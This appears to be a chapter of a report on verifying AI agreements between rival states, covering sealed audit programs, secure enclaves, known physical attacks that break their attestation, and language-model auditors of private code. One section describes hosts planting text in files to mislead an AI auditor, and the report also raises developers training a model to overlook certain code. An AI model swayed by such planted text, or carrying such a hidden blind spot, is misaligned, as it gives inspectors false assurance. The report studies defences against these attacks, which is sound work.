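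Linus Åkesson of Sweden won the contest with code that the organiser, Scott Craver, called completely innocent-looking, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*. The organisation added that there were no standards for writing or reviewing arms control software. The contest shows that a short, readable program can still hide a trap, but it didn't measure how often careful reviewers would miss one, and a stricter language than C would rule out some of the tricks.

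### Small programs and proofs

Short programs are still much easier to review than long ones. Xie and colleagues cut the part of their service that handles users' messages down to 851 lines of code, and left accounts, billing and scheduling outside the protected area. The parties could build a sealed program the same way, with a short final section that controls everything the program outputs.

They could then prove properties of that section. A *machine-checked proof* is a chain of logical steps showing that a program has a stated property for every possible input, and a separate program checks each step. Suppose the example lab's program may output only "no", "yes", "unsure" or, if the run fails, "error". The proof should be fairly simple if the final section picks its output from a fixed list of those four words and no other part of the program can send anything out. It would cover the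 12-character trigger and any other input nobody thought to test.

This proof would help the host far more than the inspector, because a program that always prints "no" would satisfy it. The inspector needs a proof that the program answers "yes" whenever a job breaks the rule, which is possible for a numerical limit but not for a rule that depends on judgement.

The host's proof also has to cover every route by which information could leave. Xie and colleagues list routes including logs, error messages, network addresses and the pattern of repeated attempts. They checked these routes with tests and code review, and left a full machine-checked proof for future work. Their guarantee doesn't cover leaks through the length of messages or the time they take.

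Timing can reveal secret information even when the output is a single word. Tolk notes that if a radiation detector finishes quickly, the source must be strong. Similarly, if a sealed program took nine hours to process one quarter's records and three to process the next, the difference would indicate something about how much research the lab had done. The program could avoid this by releasing every answer at a fixed time.

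The Los Alamos procedure bans any component that one side doesn't fully understand, and nobody fully understands how a large language model reaches its answers, even if its weights are public. The parties would have to relax the ban or keep language models out of the check.

### AI reviewers

AI systems can now do some of the code review. Xie and colleagues planted ten violations of their design's security rules and had two ordinary AI coding agents look for them. One agent found eight and the other found all ten. Ten flaws make a small test, because an agent that detects only 74% of such flaws would still find all ten about one time in 20.

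A trap built by a government would also differ from the planted flaws, because the government could test its code against the available agents and revise the trap until none of them detected it. Each side would therefore want at least one reviewer that the other couldn't test against, perhaps an unreleased model of its own.

Cheaper review by AI would make the program easier to update. A single changed line can introduce a trap, so both sides should examine every new version. If they relied on human experts alone, they might put off necessary changes. The Banbury centre, with about 40 staff, completed 42 product evaluations in 2019. AI reviewers would also help a state with few specialists, if it had a capable model of its own or could trust someone else's.

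AI systems could write the proofs as well. Neither side would need to trust the system that wrote a proof, because the proof checker would reject any faulty step. People would still have to read the proven property and decide whether it was the one they needed. For example, a proof that the program prints one of four words would not show the host that the program can't leak information through the timing of its output.

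Even with better tools, each side might hide the flaws it finds. A host searching for leaks might discover a flaw that produces false "no" answers and have little reason to mention it. An inspector who found a leak might keep quiet too. Even in Banbury, where the centre normally told the government, the network operators and Huawei about flaws at the same time, officials could delay giving Huawei the details of a nationally significant flaw, and did so in 2019. Each side would have to find the flaws that could hurt it itself, and the side with the weaker AI would be more likely to sign a program containing a flaw that only the other side had found.

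## The computer the program runs on

An inspector who knows every line of the sealed program can still get a false answer if the lab runs something else. A digital signature on the answer doesn't prevent this by itself. The program signs with a secret key, and if that key is in the memory of an ordinary server, the lab can copy it and sign a "no" without running the program. The computer therefore has to keep the signing key from the lab and the lab's records from the inspector.

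### Four places to run it

The parties could run the program on the host's servers, the inspector's laptop, a machine that both sides guard, or a secure enclave. A secure enclave is a part of a processor that is meant to be closed even to the machine's operator, and it could be in the host's data centre or a cloud company's.

| Place | Who could alter the run | Who could read the records |
|---|---|---|
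| Host's servers | The host, without difficulty | Only the host |
| Inspector's laptop | The inspector, and the host if it ever has the laptop alone | The inspector and the host |
| Machine under joint guard | Neither side alone, unless the guard fails or someone altered a part beforehand | The host, and the inspector only through a hidden flaw |
| Enclave in the host's data centre | The host, if it breaks the chip's protection or the chipmaker helps it | The host, which has them anyway |
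| Enclave in a cloud company's data centre | The cloud company, if it breaks the protection or the chipmaker helps it | The host, and the cloud company by the same means |

Running the program on the host's servers resembles a German tax audit in which the company does the analysis. The difference is that a tax auditor can demand the data and repeat the test, which an inspector at an AI lab couldn't routinely do.

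The laptop has the opposite problem, since the lab would have to copy its records onto a machine that the inspector controls. The host could examine the laptop in advance and keep its storage afterwards, much as the rules for chemical analysers allow. But the inspector would then want a seal on the storage too, so both sides would be guarding the laptop.

Joint guarding protects both sides, but they have to pay for guards at every lab around the clock. An enclave is appealing because the chip is supposed to keep the operator out without guards.

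### How an enclave shows what it is running

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, distinguish two ways the owner of a computer can cheat its users. The owner can look at their data, or run a different program from the one they asked for and send back false results. An enclave is meant to prevent both.

The protection starts at the factory, where the chipmaker builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the chipmaker publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can then check that a signature came from a genuine chip. For the example lab, a run might go like this:

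1. The computer starts the enclave, and the chip creates a new key that encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. The key disappears when the enclave stops.
2. The software loads in layers, from the firmware through the operating system to the sealed program. Each layer computes a hash of the next one before handing over control. These hashes are called *measurements*.
3. The enclave creates a pair of keys for this run only. The private key never leaves the enclave.
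4. The host and the inspector each send a random number and receive a report that the chip has signed. The report contains the measurements, the run's public key and the random number, which shows that the report is new. This signed report is the *attestation*.
5. Each side checks the chip's certificate and its own random number, then compares the measurements with those of the approved build, which it can reproduce from the source code.
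6. If everything matches, the host encrypts the quarter's records so that only this enclave can open them, and sends them in. The inspector sends the hashes that the lab handed over each evening.
7. The program checks the records against the hashes and runs the query. Its final section outputs one of the four permitted words. The enclave signs that word with the run's private key and shuts down.

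The signature should also cover the hashes of the program and the records, so the host can't present last quarter's "no" as this quarter's answer.

Attestation covers the software as it loads, so the approved build must not allow changes afterwards. If the build allowed remote logins, an administrator could wait for the chip to sign the report and then edit the program. Developers therefore remove support for remote logins, keyboards and screens from the enclave's software and restrict the messages it can send.

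Whoever operates the machine can still switch it off. The host can't tell during a run whether the answer will be "yes", because the result stays inside the enclave until the end, but it could interrupt any run it was worried about. The agreement would have to treat an interrupted run as a missing answer and require another run.

Outsiders also can't rebuild the lowest layer of software, the chip's own firmware, because its source code is secret. According to Trask and colleagues, everyone who uses a given chip gets the same firmware, so an operator can't use that layer to target one victim. In their view, outsiders then mainly have to trust that the operator and the chipmaker won't collude.

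A company renting a cloud server can reasonably assume that the chipmaker won't certify a false key. That is a much larger assumption in an agreement between the United States and China, because Intel, AMD and Nvidia, whose enclaves researchers have used most, are all American. A Chinese inspector at an American lab would have to assume that the US government couldn't get any of them to certify a false key.

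### The 2024 and 2026 pilots

The 2024 trial between Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute used an enclave on Microsoft's cloud that combined an AMD processor with an Nvidia H100 chip. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues say they believe it was the first practical test of H100 enclaves for an AI evaluation involving two organisations. GPT-2 and five rows of biology data, both public, stood in for secret material.

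A researcher wrote the evaluation using mock data, and both organisations signed the code. Attestation services run by Microsoft and Nvidia checked the enclave, which then received the model and the questions over encrypted connections. A shared log recorded every action.

With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the data, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the participants spent the rest agreeing on what to run. They found that the process exposed them to a lot of technical detail, and suggested something like the padlock icon browsers show for a secure website. The trial did not hide the model's architecture, and a leak would have harmed neither side.

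Google DeepMind took a risk in the second pilot by letting outside organisations test one of its proprietary models. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced on 27 August, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that the organisations ran their tests without seeing the model's weights and that Google couldn't see their questions. Evaluators want to keep test questions secret because a developer that has them may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores then mean little.

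The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested it with prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark produced by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts on harmful content in a Singaporean context.

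For AVERI's test, Google loaded the weights into an enclave on its own cloud, with an Intel processor and one H100. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's responses and had its staff grade them. The pilot showed that two organisations would entrust real secrets to an enclave. The technical report gives neither the model's scores nor the cost in dollars, but it identifies legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. The enclave itself slows the computation by less than 5%, according to Nvidia.

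AVERI had to take several things on trust. In the original design, Google could black out parts of the code that runs the model, and a software tool would confirm that the hidden parts called only functions on an approved list, none of which could send data out of the enclave. However, Gemini's software uses Google's own versions of many functions, and replacing them with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering. AVERI agreed to go ahead although nobody outside Google could inspect all the code.

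The evaluators also couldn't reproduce the builds of Google's enclave operating system. Its source code is open and an outside party validates the build process, but each build uses Google's private signing keys. Google's services signed and verified the attestation report as well. Trask, Messing and colleagues acknowledge that this increases the trust placed in Google, which also owned the model and ran the data centre. A cooperative evaluator might accept that, but an inspector from a rival state would be relying on the inspected party to vouch for its own computer.

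Both pilots tested models, and neither examined a lab's internal code, experiment logs or job records. Some of the method would carry over to an inspection, including joint approval of the code and attestation before either side sends in data. An inspection would be simpler in one respect, because both sides would have read the sealed program and neither would need to hide code from the other.

Other parts remain untested. AVERI received the model's full responses, so its test did not show that a program could make the judgement inside the enclave and release only a single word. AVERI also knew that its own prompts were genuine. In an inspection, all the records would come from the host, and the enclave would process them even if some were missing.

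### What a protected run costs

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used a prototype at the University of Cambridge to measure the cost of an enclave. An auditor and a model's developer each load encrypted material into the enclave, which runs the audit in a sandbox and releases one overall result. An attestation in a public log ties that result to hashes of the model, the audit code and the test data, so someone who uses the model later can check that it is the one the auditor tested.

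The prototype ran a compressed version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no graphics chip, so the model ran on an ordinary processor. The researchers used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and measured the cost in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

| | Processor with enclave | Same processor power, no enclave | Graphics chip, no enclave |
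|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same processing power without one, mainly because it needed a larger machine. It cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. Most of that difference comes from not using a graphics chip, since by the paper's figures even the unprotected processor cost 21.7 times as much as the chip.

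The example lab's first check left about 110 flagged jobs for a more careful reading. If a language model needed 20,000 tokens per job, reading them all would take about two weeks and cost $128 on the prototype, or take three hours and cost less than $3 on the graphics chip. Reading all 100,000 jobs would take 34 years on the prototype, or 115 days on one graphics chip at a cost of about $2,400. A model good enough to judge research code would be larger and cost more, but if the enclave included graphics chips, a quarterly check would still be a trivial expense for a frontier lab.

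Larger models are becoming easier to run this way. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that an enclave could include only one graphics chip. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes enclaves that use several of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and encrypt the links between them. The chips release the session keys only after the attestation succeeds.

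### An operator with the chip in hand

The more serious objection to enclaves is that an AI lab under inspection would have the chip in its own building for months, with skilled engineers, possibly its government's help, and a strong reason to defeat the protection. By contrast, cloud customers mostly worry about a break-in or a dishonest employee.

If the enclave is at the lab, a lab that wanted to cheat would try to get the chip's attestation key. With that key, it could produce a valid attestation for an ordinary server with no enclave, and then sign any answer it liked. It would gain nothing by reading the records inside the enclave, because they are its own. If the enclave were in a cloud company's data centre, the lab would have more to fear, because the cloud company might be able to read those records.

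In 2025, researchers published three physical attacks called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Each uses a small device fitted between the processor and its memory. The Battering RAM device costs about $50. The Hacker News (2025) reported that a rogue cloud provider, or an insider with limited physical access, could use it to compromise attestation and insert back doors into protected programs. The researchers told SecurityWeek that no software or firmware update could fix the problem.

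WireTap and Battering RAM worked only with an older type of memory. TEE.fail, published that October, works with the current type on recent Intel and AMD processors, and hobbyists could build the equipment for under $1,000. SecurityWeek reported that the attack also breaks the attestation of Nvidia's graphics chips, because their enclaves depend on the processor's. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's design, had already pointed out that the design inherits the processor makers' assumptions about attackers.

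The chipmakers did not dispute the findings. AMD replied to TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix because its enclaves are not designed to withstand physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) took the same position. After Battering RAM, Intel had urged customers to protect their machines physically. That is sensible advice for a cloud company, but it doesn't help an inspector when the suspect is the person with access. The makers do sometimes fix physical attacks. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 against a different attack that also required physical access.

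Physical security would not have stopped two attacks published in 2026. Tom's Hardware described a flaw called Fabricked, which let a malicious operator read enclave memory and forge attestation reports on AMD servers by tampering with the motherboard's firmware. Cloud companies normally control that firmware, and a lab that ran its own servers would too. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrated a software-only attack that extracts the root secret behind attestation on one generation of AMD server chips. Manufacturers can often fix a software flaw with an update, and an inspector can reject attestations from out-of-date firmware, but an update can't replace a secret built into the chip at the factory.

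An inspector could reduce the risk by accepting signatures from only one chip, which both sides had bought at random and kept under seal since. A key stolen from any other chip would then be useless. The machine would need a joint guard, though, so the parties would lose the enclave's main advantage.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several makers, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. They warn that this makes a leak more likely, because breaking any one enclave exposes the data. That matters less when the data belong to the lab that houses the machines. But the TEE.fail attack worked on both Intel and AMD processors, so a lab that could break one maker's enclave might well break another's.

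Academic researchers found these flaws on small budgets and published them. A government that found one could keep it secret and use it for years. Enclaves therefore seem adequate for an audit within one country, where a lab caught tampering would face prosecution, and for cloud data centres whose operator has no stake in the result. Between rival states, results from an unguarded enclave at the host's site would be weak evidence.

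### Small clusters that both sides secure

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, Cankaya assumes that rival states will never trust the same chip. Cankaya doubts that they would rely on commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, let alone their own, and argues that researchers should largely stop trying to build a processor both sides can trust, something nuclear arms control specialists have achieved only with extremely simple chips.

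Cankaya proposes at least three small computer clusters in a guarded area inside the host's data centre, connected to the outside only by a few controlled links. The host trusts one cluster, the inspector trusts another and a third party trusts the third. The clusters' hardware and software come from different suppliers, so a single flaw is unlikely to affect them all.

For the example lab, the quarter's records would enter through an optical fibre that splits into three, so each cluster would receive the same data. Each cluster would check the records against the evening hashes and run the query. The result would leave only if all three clusters agreed on it, and both sides would receive a copy.

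To get a false "no", the host would have to subvert its own cluster, the inspector's and the third party's. If it altered only its own, it could block a "yes", because the clusters would disagree and no answer would be released, but the disagreement would trigger an investigation. Cankaya expects a cheating state to want to stay hidden, so even a moderate chance of exposure may deter it.

The host has to let a machine built by its rival read its source code. To make this acceptable, Cankaya's design controls the links with parts that contain no computing logic. A fibre splitter is little more than strands of glass fused together, and either side can examine one under a microscope. One-way links stop data from flowing back along the input fibre. The host's own equipment receives and resends each outgoing message, which removes any signal hidden in the light or its timing. A second splitter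 returns a copy to the inspector's cluster, which can confirm that the host changed nothing.

All three clusters have to produce identical results, which is easy for ordinary code but harder for a language model. Different chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, and this could turn a "no" into an "unsure" on a borderline job. Cankaya reports that an emulator exactly reproduced another machine's arithmetic for a 4-billion-parameter model, using details such as the hardware type, the software versions and the number of requests processed together. The emulator is a proof of concept, and Cankaya hasn't optimised it for speed.

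Nobody has built the complete system, and the working paper invites engineers to find faults in it. Cankaya lists several unsolved problems:

- how to install each side's equipment without giving anyone a chance to tamper with it
- how to supply power safely, since power lines can carry hidden signals
- how to feed in data and instructions, because some device has to produce the signal before the fibre splits
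- how many technical failures to tolerate, given that the inspector's cluster could leak one bit each time it failed on purpose

The parties would also need a procedure to determine whether a disagreement was an accident or an attempt to cheat. Cankaya leaves this partly political question aside.

Baker and colleagues reached a similar idea in a broader survey of ways to verify AI agreements. They list small clusters that both sides can physically secure and tamper-proof enclosures for servers as work still to be done. They think that states could eventually achieve this, but that a determined violator could probably get around the technical methods until research has advanced substantially. They recommend running pilots and having independent teams try to break the equipment.

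Both proposals mainly aim to check what thousands of AI chips are doing, which can mean rerunning parts of a lab's training. Searching a quarter's records is a much smaller job. At the speeds in the Cambridge tests, ten graphics chips could read all the example lab's jobs in less than two weeks, so each of the three clusters might fit in a single rack. A cluster for records would probably be cheaper to build and guard than one for checking training runs. The parties could also practise on invented records before a lab risked real ones.

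A lab with several data centres would need a guarded area in each, or a single shared one. Cankaya notes that each additional site is another place where secrets could leak to the inspector. But with a shared area, the lab would have to send records out of the buildings where it keeps them, and Cankaya's standard design doesn't allow that even for encrypted data.

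## AI auditors that answer yes-or-no questions about private code

Even on a computer both sides trust, a fixed script can answer only questions that someone can reduce to exact rules. It can't determine whether a piece of code implements a new training method, because no list of features separates new methods from old ones.

Suppose a researcher at the example lab changes three lines in a standard optimiser, the part of a training program that adjusts a model's parameters. A script can find those lines by comparing the file with the published version. But the lab's code differs from published versions in thousands of places, mostly because of bug fixes, speed improvements and renamed variables. To pick out the changes that matter, a reader has to work out what each change does, why someone made it and whether anyone has published the idea.

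A human inspector could answer yes-or-no questions about a lab's private code, but would leave with the lab's secrets. A language model could read the code inside a secure enclave and release only its verdict. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that ordinary attestation can't show an outsider whether a private program has the property they care about. A model in the enclave can judge the private code, and the enclave can sign the verdict together with a hash of that code. The paper leaves open how reliable such audits are when someone has written the code to pass them.

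### A model as the trusted third party

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes an earlier and more general form of the idea, in which a capable model could act as an intermediary that both sides trust. The parties agree on the model, the prompt, the permitted inputs and the permitted outputs. In one of the paper's examples, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores its customers' data safely. The model reads the company's code and database but can output only "yes" or "no".

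The proposal requires three things:

- The model keeps nothing from one run to the next.
- Information enters and leaves only by fixed routes that the parties can check.
- The model is able to do the task and does it honestly.

In January 2025, Shumailov and colleagues considered all three only partly achievable. Enclaves help with the first two. The third can't be proved cryptographically, because nobody can turn an open-ended question into an exact mathematical function and then prove that the model computes it.

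They also tested a model on a question with an exact answer. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, had to check whether a colouring of a network gave any two connected points the same colour. It was right only 35% of the time, but it did better when it wrote a program to do the checking. Newer models are far more capable, but it still makes sense to leave exact calculations to ordinary code. In the example lab, code should calculate the speed of the links between chips, and the model should judge only what a job was for.

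Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a version in an enclave with an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100. They ran open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which answered questions about private documents in free text. Another model, from a different company, checked each answer for sensitive details and rewrote it if it found any. A program that outputs a single word wouldn't need the rewriting, but it could guard against timing leaks as they did, by having the model always generate the same number of tokens. Duddu and He tested their system on general reading and knowledge questions, not on code.

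### How an audit runs

Antony Rowstron of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency designed a system specifically for questions about private files, and described it in *Agentic Witnessing* in April 2026. It has three parties. The host keeps the files and supplies them on request. The inspector has a language model that breaks a broad question into small true-or-false ones. The auditor, a separate program that also uses a language model, runs in an enclave, reads the files and answers. Both sides can examine the auditor's source code. At the example lab, an audit would go like this:

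1. The host signs a ticket that limits how many questions the inspector may ask and how many requests the auditor may make for each.
2. The host starts the auditor in an enclave, and attestation shows both sides that it is the agreed program.
3. The host computes a hash of every file and gives the auditor a signed list of file names and hashes.
4. The inspector sends a question, such as whether any training script exchanges model updates between sites.
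5. The auditor looks for evidence with three tools, which list files, read a file or search the whole collection. It recomputes the hash of each file it reads, and stops the audit if the hash doesn't match the list.
6. The auditor settles on true, false, unsure or error. A filter written in ordinary code blocks any other output.
7. The host countersigns the answer. The auditor then signs it together with the question and sends the inspector the result as a certificate.
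8. At the end of the session, the auditor writes a report of its reasoning and encrypts it so that only the host can read it. Both sides receive a copy.

The host and the auditor also keep a running record of their messages as a chain of hashes:

*H*ᵢ = hash(*H*ᵢ₋₁, requestᵢ, replyᵢ)

The first entry covers the ticket and the list of files. Both parties sign as the chain grows, so neither can later remove or change a message without breaking every link after it. Rowstron checked the protocol with two formal verification tools and confirmed that outsiders can't forge a certificate and that any text the auditor reads becomes part of the signed record. These results concern the messages and don't establish that the model understood what it read.

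Two steps give the host more power than an inspection between rivals could allow. The host countersigns each answer, so it sees an unfavourable one before the inspector does and could refuse to sign. An agreement would have to treat that refusal like any other missing answer. The host also operates the search tool, so it could leave incriminating files out of the results. The auditor would detect this only if it later requested one of those files. A sealed program could avoid this by loading all the files into the enclave and searching them there.

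### Twenty-one codebases

Rowstron tested the system on 21 computer science projects whose papers and code are public, and had the auditor treat the code as private. The codebases ranged from 3 to 26 megabytes. The inspector's model had to answer five broad questions for each project. As a control, Rowstron repeated every audit with a wrong paper, chosen at random from the same 21. Gemini CLI, a coding tool, was then given full access to the papers and code, answered the questions, and compared its answers with those from the first round.

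| Question | Answers with the right paper | Answers with a wrong paper | First-round answers the coding tool disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the code implement what the paper describes? | 18 yes, 2 partial, 1 no | 21 no | 0 |
| Is there good evidence that the code produced the paper's results? | 19 yes, 2 no | 21 no | 0 |
| Is the code complete, and is there evidence that it works? | 17 yes, 4 no | 6 of 21 changed | 5 |
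| Is it of production or prototype quality? | 16 prototype, 5 production | 4 of 21 changed | 2 |
| Does it implement its cryptography correctly? | 5 yes, 14 no, 2 not applicable | 8 of 21 changed | 4 |

Audits took 20 to 85 minutes with the right papers, and the longest audit with a wrong paper took 91 minutes. Nearly all of this time was spent waiting for the language model. The inspector's model generated 23 to 54 small questions per project, and the auditor made 204 to 1,046 requests for files and searches.

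Broad questions took about 11 minutes each on average. At that rate, asking one question about each of the 110 jobs flagged by the example lab's first check would take about 20 hours. Asking it about all 100,000 jobs would take more than two years, or about eight days with 100 copies of the auditor.

The answers to the first two questions are encouraging. Five were unexpectedly "partial" or "no", but they seemed correct when Rowstron looked into them. For example, one paper described an Android app, but the repository contained no mobile code. Another project's experiment scripts were missing, apparently because they were in a different branch of the repository, so the auditor was right about the files it had but couldn't check the ones it wasn't given.

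The auditor also caught a discrepancy in Rowstron's own project. An early draft of the paper described limits on the number of questions, but Rowstron had not yet programmed them, and the auditor reported that they were missing.

Answers to the last three questions were less consistent. These questions don't refer to the paper, so the control was in effect a second run of the same audit, and 18 of the 63 answers changed. Five of the answers about cryptography switched between "yes" and "no". If a host could ask for a rerun after an unfavourable answer, it would often get a better one, so the parties would have to fix the number of runs in advance.

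The coding tool disagreed with 11 of the 105 answers. In three of these, the tool and the auditor both answered "yes" but gave different reasons. Other errors were more serious. According to the tool, the auditor reported cryptographic flaws in a project that had no cryptography of its own. It also judged a codebase complete even though the source files were empty shells and it had separately answered that the code did not implement the paper. The system kept no information from one broad question to the next, so it didn't detect the contradiction.

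Questions about quality and correctness are very open to interpretation. Rowstron's simpler questions, such as whether any file imports a particular software library, took about two minutes or less, and the auditor got all six right. Inspectors would do better to ask about specific facts and to define any word that careful readers might understand differently.

The set-up also fell short of a real inspection. The test computer had no suitable enclave, so Rowstron emulated the enclave and its attestation. The model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, ran on an outside company's servers, so parts of the supposedly private code left the host. Rowstron calls this a significant compromise, made because the best models gave better results than any that would fit in the enclave. Few Chinese labs would accept an audit that sent their code to Google. Google's double-blind pilot in August 2026 put one of its proprietary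 models inside an enclave, so the compromise may soon be unnecessary.

Rowstron did not check every answer by hand. The coding tool was a weak substitute for an independent expert because it also used a Gemini model, had access to the auditor's verdicts and sometimes needed hints from a person. It may have agreed with the other 94 answers partly because similar models make the same mistakes.

### Finding a small mismatch

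The control that paired code with the wrong papers was an easy test, because a paper about video streaming has little in common with code for managing memory. But a lab hiding restricted research would show the auditor code that matched its description almost everywhere.

*SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) tests models on a task closer to this kind of audit, finding mismatches between papers and their code. It includes 92 real mismatches, mostly in AI research, collected from bug reports and attempts to reproduce results. The best of the 22 models tested found only 46.7% of them. The stronger models were usually right when they reported a mismatch. In a hand-checked sample of reports that matched none of the known mismatches, 94% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 86% of GPT-5's were valid. Misses matter more than false reports in an audit, because a person can dismiss a false report, but a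 missed mismatch gives false assurance.

Models had the most difficulty when the code did something important that the paper left out. An inspector would be looking for such omissions, since undeclared research is work that the lab's description leaves out. A description gives a model a list of things to look for in the code, but to find an omission, the model has to identify which of thousands of undescribed details are important.

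Performance also fell as the input got longer. The median paper and codebase totaled about 57,000 tokens, and a frontier lab's code would be many times longer. Most models did worst on the newest papers, probably because some of the older ones were in their training data. Rowstron's auditor may have had the same advantage with 21 published projects, but wouldn't have it with a lab's unpublished code.

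Later systems do much better. *Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divided the work between several AI agents. Some looked for each of the paper's claims in the code, while others looked for each important step of the code in the paper. With GPT-5.4, the system found 80.4% of the 92 mismatches, compared with 58.7% for the same model working as a single agent. About 94% of the multi-agent system's reports were correct. The improvement was largest for things the paper had left out.

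The earlier calculation for the example lab assumed that a second check would confirm 95% of the violations that reached it. At 80%, the check would confirm seven or eight of the nine or ten violating jobs, which is still more than enough to expose the lab. A lab with a single violating job would have a one-in-five chance of getting it past this stage. Its chances would be better if it disguised the job, since nobody had deliberately hidden the mismatches in the dataset.

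### Text written to mislead the auditor

A language model receives both its instructions and the files it inspects as text. A dishonest host could therefore plant text in its files to change the verdict. A simple script with fixed rules doesn't have this weakness. Rowstron considers planted text the only attack open to the host under the protocol, and concedes that the auditor can't do its job without reading such text.

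His main defence is that an attempt to mislead the auditor leaves evidence. The hashes fix every file before the first question, so the host can't change the text in response to what the auditor does. Everything the auditor reads also enters the chain the host has signed. The inspector can ask directly whether the files contain anything intended to mislead an AI reader.

The encrypted report that would expose planted text is a good deterrent only if somebody eventually reads it, and only the host has the key. When planted text fools the auditor, the inspector receives an ordinary favourable answer and has no reason to be suspicious. The inspector could ask the auditor about planted text, but text that fools it on one question might also fool it on that one. Within one country, a court could order the host to decrypt the report, but an agreement between rival states would need its own rule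 for decrypting it.

Inspectors could have the right to open a random sample of reports at the lab. If they opened one in ten, a host that had misled the auditor in ten audits would face a 65% chance that they opened at least one of those reports. The full-time human auditors that Scher suggests stationing in labs could read the sampled reports. The United States has stationed inspectors at its nuclear power plants in this way since 1978. The host could also be required to keep the files for several years so that a better model could repeat the audit. Hashes would show that the files hadn't changed, and the host would have to mislead models that didn't exist when it wrote the text.

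A second defence is to approve several models and choose one at random once the host can no longer change its files. If the misleading text worked on only one of five models, the host would have a 20% chance of success and an 80% chance of leaving a failed attempt on record.

The real benefit is probably smaller, because models tend to fail in similar ways. Allen and colleagues cite research showing that prompts designed to defeat one model's safeguards also work on others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models often make the same errors even without such prompts, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

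A majority vote doesn't solve this problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4%. An inspector might therefore do better to follow up whenever any model says "yes". This would produce more false flags, so it would suit a second check on about a hundred jobs better than a first check on 100,000.

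The third defence is for each side to put its own filter in front of the auditor and keep the filter's workings secret. The inspector's filter would check the host's files for misleading text, and the host's filter would check the inspector's questions for the same thing. A host can't rehearse against a filter it has never seen, so this is probably the best of the three defences against a well-prepared state.

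However, the inspector's filter would read the host's records without the host's approval, which a sealed system is supposed to prevent. Even if the filter could only pass a file or raise an alarm, the inspector could rig the alarms to reveal a secret technique. The inspector could give the host a hash of the filter in advance and disclose the filter itself a year later. The host could then check for such a trick, but the secret might already have leaked.

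None of these defences would stop text that misled every available model and got past the filter. The parties can limit the damage by using ordinary code instead of models for as many checks as possible. For example, a planted sentence can't change a script's count of the chips a job used, even if it misleads a model about the job's purpose.

### Whose model both states would accept

The host mainly worries that the model might reveal secrets, which the filter on its output largely prevents, whoever built the model. The inspector has more reason to care who built it, because a developer could train a model to overlook code with a particular feature, and nobody knows how to rule that out by examining billions of parameters. Each state would therefore have as much reason to distrust the other's model as the other's chips.

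Shumailov and colleagues point out that full attestation in practice requires a model with public weights and open-source software around it. Each state could then confirm which model was running and test its own identical copy. But the host could also rehearse on its copy, as it could with appeals, so they note that open models may not be the best choice.

A secret model would make it harder for the host to rehearse, but the host couldn't examine the model. Its owner would also have to send the weights to an enclave in a rival's building, where the host could try the physical attacks that researchers have already demonstrated. A state would be unlikely to risk its most capable model there.

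Using two models, one from each state, may be the most acceptable arrangement. The program would answer "no" only if both models did, and "unsure" if they disagreed. A hidden weakness in one model would then not be enough to clear a guilty lab. If each model missed 20% of violations, both would miss the same violation 4% of the time if their misses were independent, and 20% of the time if their misses coincided completely. Models from different developers share fewer errors than models from the same developer, so the actual rate should be between the two. False flags would increase, to as much as 2% of innocent jobs if each model wrongly flagged 1%.

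The performance gap between the two countries' models needn't be an obstacle. With DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model, the system built by Liu and colleagues found 75.0% of the mismatches, about five percentage points less than with the American GPT-5.4. The scores hardly changed when one model read the papers and the other read the code. Liu and colleagues call these F1 scores, which account for both missed mismatches and false reports. But where a single model did both jobs, the scores equal the paper's figures for the share of reports that were correct, so they may not account for missed mismatches.

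The states would have to replace their auditor models regularly, whichever ones they chose. A model can identify a method as new only by comparing it with known methods, and its training data includes only those published before a cutoff date. An auditor trained two years ago would flag every technique published since then as a possible violation. The states could give the auditor a dated library of published methods and add to it each quarter, but they would have to agree on every addition, because a method in the library would no longer count as new.

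## Cryptographic proofs that need no trusted computer

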